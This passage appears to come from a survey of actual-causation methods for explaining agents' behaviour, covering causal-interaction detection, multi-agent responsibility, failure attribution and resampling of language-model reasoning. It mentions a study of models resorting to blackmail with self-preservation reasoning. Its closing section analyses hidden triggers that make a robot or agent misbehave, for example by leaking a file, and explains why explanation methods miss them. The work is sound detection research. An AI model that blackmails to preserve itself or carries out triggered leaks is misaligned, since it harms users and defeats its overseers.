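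The test with six factors matters most for explaining agents in crowded places. With one or two factors, NCII and JACI made almost no mistakes, but with six, each was wrong about a quarter of the time, even with a million states to learn from. The two-dimensional physical environments have few objects, so it is hard to know how well either method would work in a room with 100 objects.

The physical tests used contacts between objects as the right answers, but a contact isn't always a cause. One shape can brush against another without noticeably changing the other's path. NCII would then detect no interaction, which is correct by its own definition but counts as an error in the test.

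The problem of rare causes is more severe here. Chuck, Feng and colleagues report that interactions occur in only 0.01% to 0.5% of steps in many of their environments. Suppose a method is wrong 5% of the time, both when there is an interaction and when there isn't. If interactions occur in 0.5% of steps, about 9% of the interactions it reports would be real. If they occur in 0.01% of steps, only about 0.2% would be.

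Such errors may be tolerable when training an agent. In *hindsight relabelling*, an agent that fails to push a block to its goal learns from the attempt as though the block's final position had been the goal. The attempt teaches it little if it never touched the block. Chuck, Feng and colleagues therefore kept only the runs in which interactions linked the agent's actions to the block or other target. Their agents needed as little as a quarter of the usual data, and did about as well with NCII's reports as with the simulator's record of contacts. A false report here adds an unhelpful run to the training data, but in an explanation it would mean giving the wrong cause.

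### Two obstacles in the way

NCII removes one object at a time, which causes trouble when two objects would each have been enough. Suppose two obstacles stand side by side across the block's path, and either would stop it. The pusher tries to move the block, and it stays put:

- If we remove the first obstacle, the second still stops the block.
- If we remove the second, the first still stops it.
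- If we remove the pusher, nothing pushes the block, and it stays put too.

Even with a perfect model of the environment, NCII would infer that none of the three had any effect, whereas a person watching would say that the obstacles stopped the block. The case has the same form as the forest fire example with the lightning and the match.

An appendix by Chuck, Feng and colleagues gives a more general definition that handles this case. It lets us remove a set of objects together, and has a minimality clause like Halpern's. Removing both obstacles lets the block move, and neither obstacle meets the condition alone, so the pair is the cause. The pair is also the cause under FAC in the one-dimensional version with both obstacles at 501. But the algorithm doesn't implement the general definition. With ten obstacles, testing single objects takes ten removals, testing pairs as well would take 55,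 and testing every set would take 1,023. The network would also have to predict scenes with several objects missing, which are likely to be less like anything in the log.

JACI does no better here. That the block will stay where it is can be predicted from its position alone, so JACI's objective does not favour keeping either obstacle.

### Longer runs and later methods

Removing an object has more complicated effects over several time steps. *Deterministic Event-Graph Substrates as World Models for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2026) studies this with CLEVRER, a set of videos of colliding objects. Its basic method answers questions about what would happen without an object by tracing which recorded events depended on it. This fails if the object had kept two others apart, because without it they would collide, and that collision isn't in the record.

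To catch such cases, the paper adds a rule that if two objects both hit a third in the actual run, they might collide with each other in its absence. The rule can't cover every case. Suppose a ball bounces off an obstacle and so misses a second ball, which never touched the obstacle. The two balls would have collided without the obstacle, but the rule doesn't consider them. An investigator who wants to know whether a robot's presence prevented an accident faces the same difficulty, and needs both a record of what happened and a model that can predict what would have happened without the robot.

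Another recent method, *CausalXRL* (2026), explains reinforcement-learning agents with a graph of dependences among features that a network has learned. For each pair of features, it estimates how much changing one would affect the other after adjusting for the rest. It assumes that no factor outside the feature set affects both. The number of comparisons grows only with the square of the number of features, which makes the method practical for larger problems. But it builds one graph for all situations, so it can show that obstacles affect blocks, but not whether a particular obstacle affected the block on a particular push.

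## Explaining what an agent did

To explain an agent's choice, we treat its action as the outcome and its policy as the equation that determines the action. The candidate causes are the agent's observations, and the definitions of an actual cause apply as before.

### The policy as the equation

Suppose a cautious pusher steps two units if positions 501 to 550 are clear, and one unit otherwise. The pusher and the block are both at 500, and the obstacle is at 540, so the pusher steps one unit and the block ends at 501.

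| Outcome | Equation | Obstacle positions that would have changed it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes the short step | Policy | 951 of 1,001 |
| The block ends at 501, given the short step | Dynamics | 1 of 1,001 |

With a threshold of 5%, the obstacle is a cause of the action but not of the block's movement. The independence condition gives the same results, because the size of the step depends only on the obstacle, while the obstacle could have affected the block only from position 501. So a list of causes of the block's movement cannot also serve as a list of causes of the agent's action.

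The pusher never came near the obstacle, so a record of contacts would leave the obstacle out. Contacts between objects served as ground truth in the physical tests of JACI and NCII, the two methods for learning causes from logs, but ground truth for a policy has to come from running the policy.

An engineer who has the policy can run it on any state. A model learned from a log may predict nonsense for a state in which two objects overlap, but running the policy shows how it actually responds. That response may still be irrelevant to why a robot acted as it did in a world where objects never overlap, so even with perfect access to the policy, we have to decide which alternative states to consider.

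In an appendix on future applications, Chuck and colleagues propose using functional actual causes (FAC) to explain policies. They expect this to be especially easy if the agent was trained with actual causes, and they warn that without a normality condition, an explanation would contain many spurious causes. They don't test the proposal, and they write that their work "does not directly relate to explanation". In their tests of JACI, the outcome is an object's next position or an artificial vector, never an agent's action. They give two examples of what an explanation might reveal: that an episode failed because the agent crashed, and that the agent injured someone. Both concern the results of an agent's actions, not the reasons for its choice. Their follow-up work with NCII used causes to train agents, and the later studies of agents' choices use other definitions.

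A test of JACI on a policy would have to account for variables that predict the agent's step without causing it. Suppose a warning lamp lights up whenever an obstacle is between 501 and 550, and the policy ignores the lamp. The lamp predicts the agent's step perfectly, so JACI's objective gives the same score for keeping the lamp as for keeping the obstacle. We could find out which one affects the step by switching off the lamp and running the policy again, but JACI learns only from the log.

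### Explaining an action by its effects

Early causal explanations of learned agents focused on the consequences of actions. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019), Madumal and others define an *action influence model*, a structural causal model in which a variable has a separate equation for each set of actions that affects it. In their example, an agent plays the strategy game StarCraft II. To explain why it built supply depots, the method traces the effects of building them to a variable that provides reward.

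A person may also want to know why the agent didn't do something else. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) replaces the agent's action with the alternative, uses a world model and the policy to simulate the next few steps, and reports how the two runs differ. This needs no normality condition, because the person asking has already chosen which alternative to compare with the agent's action.

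Such explanations describe what an action helped achieve, which may not be why the agent chose it. A trained policy might build depots whenever a certain number appears on the screen, and the depots would still lead to reward. To find out what prompted the choice, we have to change what the agent observed.

Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, also start from the actions. They add random perturbations to a policy's actions while it runs and record the effect on the total reward. From this they learn a much simpler causal model, which should respond to interventions in roughly the same way as the full system. The choice of perturbations limits the counterfactuals, so small ones allow comparison only with slight variations on the agent's behaviour. The result explains in general why the policy succeeds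 or fails, so it doesn't identify the actual causes of a single choice.

The further a simulated alternative runs, the less evidence the actual run provides about it. Suppose a robot skidded on a wet patch, and we want to know what would have happened if it had turned left two steps earlier. The skid is evidence about the other route if that route crosses the same patch, but if it leads into a different corridor, the counterfactual is just a new simulation. *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) therefore restricts alternative runs to those that the actual run still influences. The strict version requires this influence at every step. Since that may leave little room to depart from what happened, a relaxed version requires it only once within a chosen number of steps.

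This restriction excludes alternatives about which the record is uninformative. It isn't a normality condition in the relevant sense, because it can allow a bizarre action if the record contains evidence about that action's consequences.

### Changing what the agent observed

In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2022) apply a formal definition of causation to the policy itself. They criticise Madumal's method for requiring a causal graph in advance and for working only with discrete actions. They model the agent's task as a *Markov decision process*, which specifies, for every state and action, the expected reward and the probability of each next state. A state consists of several factors, such as a robot's position and the time until it breaks down. They hold the policy fixed, change the factors and check whether the action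 changes.

The MeanRESP algorithm uses the 2005 version of Halpern and Pearl's definition and gives each cause a responsibility score. If no other factor has to change first, the score is the share of the candidate cause's values that would have changed the action. This is the share that α₁-necessity compares with a threshold. If β other factors have to change first, the algorithm averages the share over the ways of changing them and divides the result by 1 + β.

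Under MeanRESP, anything with a score above zero is a cause, so the score ranks causes without removing any. For the cautious pusher, an obstacle at 540 would score 0.95. For a policy that reacts to only one of the obstacle's positions, an obstacle elsewhere would score 0.001 and still count as a cause.

Nashed and colleagues suggest limiting how many other factors may change, and they describe this as equivalent to requiring a minimum score. But the two rules give different results for a distant obstacle. It can change the action without any other factor changing, so it passes even the strictest limit on other factors, but a minimum score of 0.05 would exclude it. Only the minimum score would work as a normality condition based on probability.

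They demonstrate the method with a robot on a small grid that has several goals, some hazards and places for repairs. These are three of their nine scenarios:

| The robot's action | What they varied | Causes, with scores |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs itself | State factors | The location suits repairs (0.64) |
| Turns left, with two steps left before it fails | State factors | Time to failure (0.85), position (0.68), ordinary location (0.60) |
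| Turns left | Rewards | The rewards at goal 3 (0.55) and goal 1 (0.30) |

The explanation in the middle row is informative because the robot would have broken down on its way to the nearer goal. The exact scores are harder to interpret. The type of location has three possible values, so the printed algorithm can give it a score of only 1/3 or 2/3 if nothing else has to change first, and at most 1/3 otherwise. The scores of 0.64 and 0.60 must come from some variation on the algorithm.

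The range of alternatives also affects what counts as a cause. Nashed and colleagues let each reward vary between −100 and 100. The reward at goal 4 was already 100, and no lower value would have changed the action, so it wasn't a cause, though it might have been with a wider range. When they change the type of location, they leave the robot where it is and turn the spot beneath it into a repair station, which can't happen if the map is fixed.

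In one scenario, Nashed and colleagues gave the robot a small reward for repairing itself instead of a penalty. The robot's best plan was then to have itself serviced repeatedly, and the reward at goal 1 was no longer a cause of its turning left. They point out that this kind of explanation can expose a badly specified objective.

To test which explanations people prefer, they also showed 189 participants three clips of a simulated car on a highway and asked them to rank seven explanations of each manoeuvre, four from the causal method and three from older heuristics. For example, a heuristic explanation for a lane change was that the car was in the left lane. The causal explanation added that a collision in that lane was about two seconds away and that the right lane was empty.

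Participants preferred the causal explanation for each type of information that also had a heuristic explanation. But they also preferred heuristic explanations based on state factors to causal ones based on rewards or transition probabilities, so the type of information mattered as well as the method. The study measured preference, so it doesn't show whether the explanations helped anyone predict what the car would do next.

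For large problems, Nashed and colleagues sample alternatives instead of trying them all, but they leave open how to choose what to sample from. In 2024, Gyevnar and others studied causal explanation in settings with several agents, with driving as their main case. They sampled counterfactuals near the actual traffic scene and used counterfactual effect size to measure which factors mattered. Their sampling acts as a normality condition based on probability, because scenes that the sampler rarely produces count as far-fetched and have little effect on the explanation. For example, if the sampler never places a pedestrian on the road, no explanation will mention that the road was clear.

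### When other agents react

When there are several agents, changing one agent's action may change what the others do. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, treat each agent's policy as a structural equation. The agent's action depends on its *information state* (the information it uses to decide) and, if the policy is random, on a random draw.

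In one of their examples, a bodyguard can put an antidote in a victim's water or in his wine. An assassin sees which drink she chooses and poisons the other. She chooses the water, so he poisons the wine, and the victim dies.

Under Halpern's 2015 definition, the assassin's action and the bodyguard's choice are both causes of the victim's death. To show that the bodyguard's choice is a cause, we hold the assassin's action at "poison the wine" and move the antidote to the wine, which saves the victim. But the assassin poisoned the wine only because the antidote was in the water. If the bodyguard had put the antidote in the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water, so she had no control over the outcome.

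A ranking doesn't solve this. Given the assassin's intentions, it is abnormal for the poison and the antidote to end up in the same drink. If we exclude such situations, the murder has no cause. The bodyguard's choice is no longer a cause, but neither is the assassin's, because every situation in which the victim survives has the poison and the antidote together.

Triantafyllou and colleagues instead propose *Counterfactual Eligibility*, which allows an action to be part of a cause only if the agent's information state is the same in the counterfactual as in reality. They start with a minimal set of actions that, if changed, would have altered the outcome, with the other agents free to react. The eligible actions in this set form the cause, and the rest form the contingency.

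In the example with two drinks, changing the assassin's action is enough by itself. He would still have seen the antidote in the water, so his action is eligible, and it is the only cause. The division matters in another of their examples, where an assassin visits the table twice. He poisons the water on the first visit and does nothing on the second, because he poisons it then only if it isn't already poisoned. To save the victim, we have to change what he does on both visits. But if he hadn't poisoned the water on the first visit, he would have found it unpoisoned on the second. Doing nothing on the second visit is therefore part of the contingency, and only the poisoning on the first visit is a cause.

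They compared the definitions on Goofspiel, a card game, in a version where the agents take 12 actions in total. Under Halpern's definition, most games had at least 13 actual causes, which is possible because a cause can be a group of actions. In most games, at least two of the 12 actions violated Counterfactual Eligibility, and at least three did with the "but for" test. Correcting for these violations and for a related minimality condition changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by a total of 50% to 112%, depending on how they calculated responsibility.

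Counterfactual Eligibility limits which counterfactuals can make something a cause, so it is a normality condition in the broad sense. But it depends on what the agent knew, and it doesn't limit how far-fetched the alternative action may be. For example, the engineer who could have crashed the chatbot meets the condition, because he would have had the same information when he took action 500 as when he took action 200, and the crash would have changed the output. We would need another condition to exclude him.

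Random policies cause a further difficulty because many different equations can produce the same probabilities but disagree about what would have happened on a particular occasion. Triantafyllou and colleagues choose a class called Gumbel-Max models, in which a change can't switch the result from A to B unless it makes B more likely relative to A. This assumption is reasonable, but we can't confirm it from logs.

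More recent work considers agents that know others will hold them responsible. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) judges an agent's contribution by how the outcome would have changed if the agent had acted differently. Its example is vehicles that must weigh a shorter journey against a penalty for causing a collision. It also notes that responsibility may depend on what each agent was capable of doing. Capability limits the alternatives, because nobody can blame a car for failing to stop faster than its brakes allow. But a capability condition doesn't exclude actions the agent could have taken that nobody would expect.

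### Finding the step that went wrong

Many language-model agents work in teams, where one plans, another searches and a third writes code. When a team fails at a task, *failure attribution* means finding the agent and the step responsible in a log that may be long. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced the problem and a benchmark, Who&When, which contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, some designed by hand and others by an algorithm. For each failure, annotators recorded the responsible agent, the step and the reason.

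*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives a formal definition:

1. Take one step of the failed run and correct it.
2. Let the rest of the run unfold from there, with the other agents reacting to the change.
3. If the task now succeeds, the step is a *decisive error*.
4. If there are several decisive errors, report the earliest.

This is the "but for" test, except that we may replace an action only with a correct one. The restriction is a prescriptive normality condition, like the ranking by which we blame the gardener and not the neighbour. Suppose a coding agent does its job properly but could have rescued the task by redoing the searcher's work. The coding agent's conduct isn't an error, so that conduct isn't a cause. Someone has to judge what each agent should have done, and in the benchmark annotators do this.

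Choosing the earliest error is a rule unrelated to normality. Suppose a searcher opens the wrong report at step 3 and a checker approves it at step 5. Correcting either step would have made the task succeed, but the rule selects only step 3, even though the checker may be easier to improve. Halpern and Hitchcock's grading tends in the opposite direction, since it favours the insurance loss over the match in their burning ship story.

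The definition also has trouble with two independent errors. If the searcher's mistake and a later calculation error would each have spoiled the answer, the task still fails when only one is corrected. Neither error is then decisive, just as neither the lightning nor the match passes the "but for" test in the forest fire. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) avoids this by defining the decisive step more loosely, as the earliest incorrect action that contributed to the failure, which here would be the searcher's mistake. The correct answer for the same log can therefore depend on the definition used.

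Some methods for this task don't test any counterfactuals. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* assigns a reward to each step and picks the step with the lowest one. It tests this method on 184 labelled failures and compares it with AgenTracer, a language model trained on about 2,500 failed runs with labelled steps. The step with the lowest reward may be the most obvious blunder, but it didn't cause the failure if the other agents corrected it immediately.

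The scoring also affects what we can learn from the results. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a later benchmark, measures how often a method finds the right agent and how often it finds the right step. It also reports a more lenient score that accepts any step close enough to the labelled one. This helps if annotators disagree about where an error began, but it can give credit for the wrong cause, since neighbouring steps may belong to different agents doing unrelated things.

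*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) doubts that there is always one right answer. It collects judgements from several experts for each failure and introduces a scoring method that allows for more than one perspective. It also questions earlier benchmarks whose labels came entirely from automated pipelines. The paper's concern applies to any definition based on correcting a step, because the accuracy of a label then depends on somebody's judgement of how the rest of the run would have gone.

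### Staying within what the model would produce

When a language model reasons in writing before it acts, we can treat each sentence of that reasoning as a possible cause of the action. The simplest test is to delete or rewrite a sentence and let the model continue. But the edited text may be something the model would never have written, so its response may reveal little about its usual reasoning.

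*Resampling* avoids this by cutting the text off just before the sentence, letting the model continue many times and comparing the results. *Thought Anchors* (2025) measures a sentence's importance by how much it shifts the distribution of final answers. The study first used a 14-billion-parameter model, then repeated the work on a different 8-billion-parameter model, with 10 correct and 10 incorrect solutions and 100 continuations at a time. The two models, both small by current standards, showed similar patterns, with sharp changes in accuracy around critical sentences.

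*Thought Branches* (2025) applies resampling to scenarios in which a model may resort to blackmail. Resampling showed that the sentences the model sometimes writes about preserving itself had little effect on whether it blackmailed anyone, although a reader would naturally take them for its motive. The paper also found that, in decision-making tasks, text inserted by hand had smaller and less stable effects than resampled alternatives.

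Resampling is a normality condition based on probability. One of the main problems with such conditions is that somebody has to decide which past runs should supply the probabilities, for example those of an obstacle's position. Resampling avoids this problem because a language model supplies its own probabilities for what it might have written next.

Resampling can still underrate a cause that is almost certain to occur. Suppose a model writes a particular sentence in 98 of 100 continuations and always acts differently without it. Drawing a new sentence at random changes the action in only 2% of cases. Comparing the continuations with and without the sentence makes the effect clear, but only two continuations lack it. The model may also leave the sentence out and then make the same point a few lines later. *Thought Branches* also examines this problem.

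Resampling also differs from the definitions of an actual cause because each continuation uses new random draws, whereas a counterfactual about one occasion keeps the original ones. Resampling therefore shows how a sentence changes the chances of an action, but it can't establish that this particular action would not have happened without the sentence.

The explanations of agents discussed so far mostly concern the environment or the policy as a whole, as *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) points out in its survey. A similar problem arises when researchers study a network's internal workings. They often replace some of its activations (the numbers it computes along the way) with values from another input and see whether the output changes. The network may never produce the resulting combination in normal operation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal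 interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that this is bound to happen eventually in a simple case, where all natural activations lie inside a circle. If the circle has a radius of 1, (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9) are inside it, but taking one coordinate from each gives (0.9, 0.9), which is outside. Such a change can trigger a mechanism that plays no part in normal operation, and the replaced activation then looks like a cause. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library, flags activations more than 2 units from the average, using a distance that accounts for their normal spread. This is a normality condition, but the cut-off needs care, because in 100 dimensions an ordinary activation is typically about 10 units away. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) uses a control instead. Its interventions pushed activations about equally far from their usual values at two positions in the text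 but had a much larger effect at one of them, so distance alone can't explain the effect. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) provides cases with known answers, so that researchers can check whether a detector finds the harmful interventions.

### A rare trigger

Normality conditions exclude far-fetched alternatives, which is risky if an agent behaves badly only in response to a far-fetched input. Suppose a delivery robot receives an order numbered from 1 to 1,000 and delivers it. A sign in the corridor shows another number from 1 to 1,000. If the sign shows 500, the robot ignores its order and drives into a restricted area. The equation has the same form as the one for the chatbot and the engineer, and we can work out the causes by hand:

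| Normality condition | Sign shows 200, robot delivers order 300 | Sign shows 500, robot enters the restricted area |
|---|---|---|
| None | Order and sign | Sign |
| Ranking by frequency, all numbers equally common | Order and sign | Sign |
| Ranking that makes 500 abnormal | Order | Sign |
| Share of alternatives, threshold of 5% | Order | Sign |
| Independence, with the regions drawn as intended | Order | Sign |

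When the trigger is present, all the conditions give the same, correct answer. Any of the other 999 numbers would have kept the robot out of the restricted area, but no other order would have. An investigator who has the policy and thinks of changing the sign will find the cause in one trial.

When the trigger is absent, explanations under the last three conditions leave out the sign. They correctly explain the delivery, since the robot went where it did because of its order. But a reader might conclude that the robot ignores signs, and even a thousand such explanations of ordinary deliveries would not reveal the trigger.

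Each condition also has a weakness here. A ranking that makes 500 abnormal works, but if it ranks by proper function, whoever writes it must already know about the trigger. If the model records only whether the trigger is present, the share rises to a half, as it did for the obstacle, and the trigger's absence becomes a cause of every delivery.

Weighting by frequency is dangerous if somebody wants to exploit the trigger. The sign that triggers the behaviour might appear on one logged trip in a million, but a person who knows about it can put it up on every trip. The probability that matters for safety then depends on that person's intentions, and past trips provide no evidence about those.

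The independence condition gives the right answers if we know the policy. JACI, which has to learn the regions, would probably fail. If the log contains no triggered run, the sign never helps to predict the robot's action, so JACI learns to hide it. When the trigger first appears, JACI has no data showing that the sign now matters.

Methods that sample close to the actual scene can miss a trigger that is present. Changing the number from 500 to 501 returns the robot to normal, but if the trigger is a picture, a slightly altered picture may still make the robot enter the restricted area. If this happens in every sampled alternative, the picture doesn't seem to matter.

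Resampling a language-model agent's reasoning has the same limitation. Suppose a phrase in the prompt makes the agent leak a file. We can resample every sentence the agent wrote afterwards, but the phrase is still there, so the agent leaks the file nearly every time and no sentence appears important. *Thought Branches* found a comparable but milder effect, in which hints that the model never mentioned had a subtle, cumulative influence on its reasoning that persisted after the hint was removed. To test the phrase, an investigator has to change the prompt, and the model's probabilities for its own text don't determine which other prompts are normal.

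Failure attribution would find the step at which the agent leaked the file, since correcting that step prevents the leak. But it considers only the agents' own steps, not phrases from a user or a web page, so it wouldn't explain why the agent leaked the file.

Some triggers work only in certain circumstances. Suppose the robot responds to the sign only if its order number is above 900, and it enters the restricted area when the sign is 500 and the order number is 950. Either another sign or an order number of 900 or below would have prevented this. The action would have changed with 99.9% of the alternative signs and 90% of the alternative order numbers, so both variables pass a threshold of 5%. FAC's clauses by themselves favour the sign alone, because they penalise naming two variables more than naming one. With the sufficiency threshold added, the explanation also includes the order number,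 since most orders would have been safe even with that sign. An engineer needs both, or she may test the sign with order number 300, see nothing unusual and dismiss the explanation.

Someone checking whether the robot is safe to use needs to know if any input would make it misbehave. Without a normality condition, Halpern's definition tests something close to this, which is why the sign appears in the first row of the table even on an ordinary trip. But the definition doesn't help find the trigger, because somebody has to try the number 500 before they can show that the sign is a cause. Trying 1,000 numbers is easy, but if the trigger is a ten-word phrase from a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁴⁷ phrases to try.
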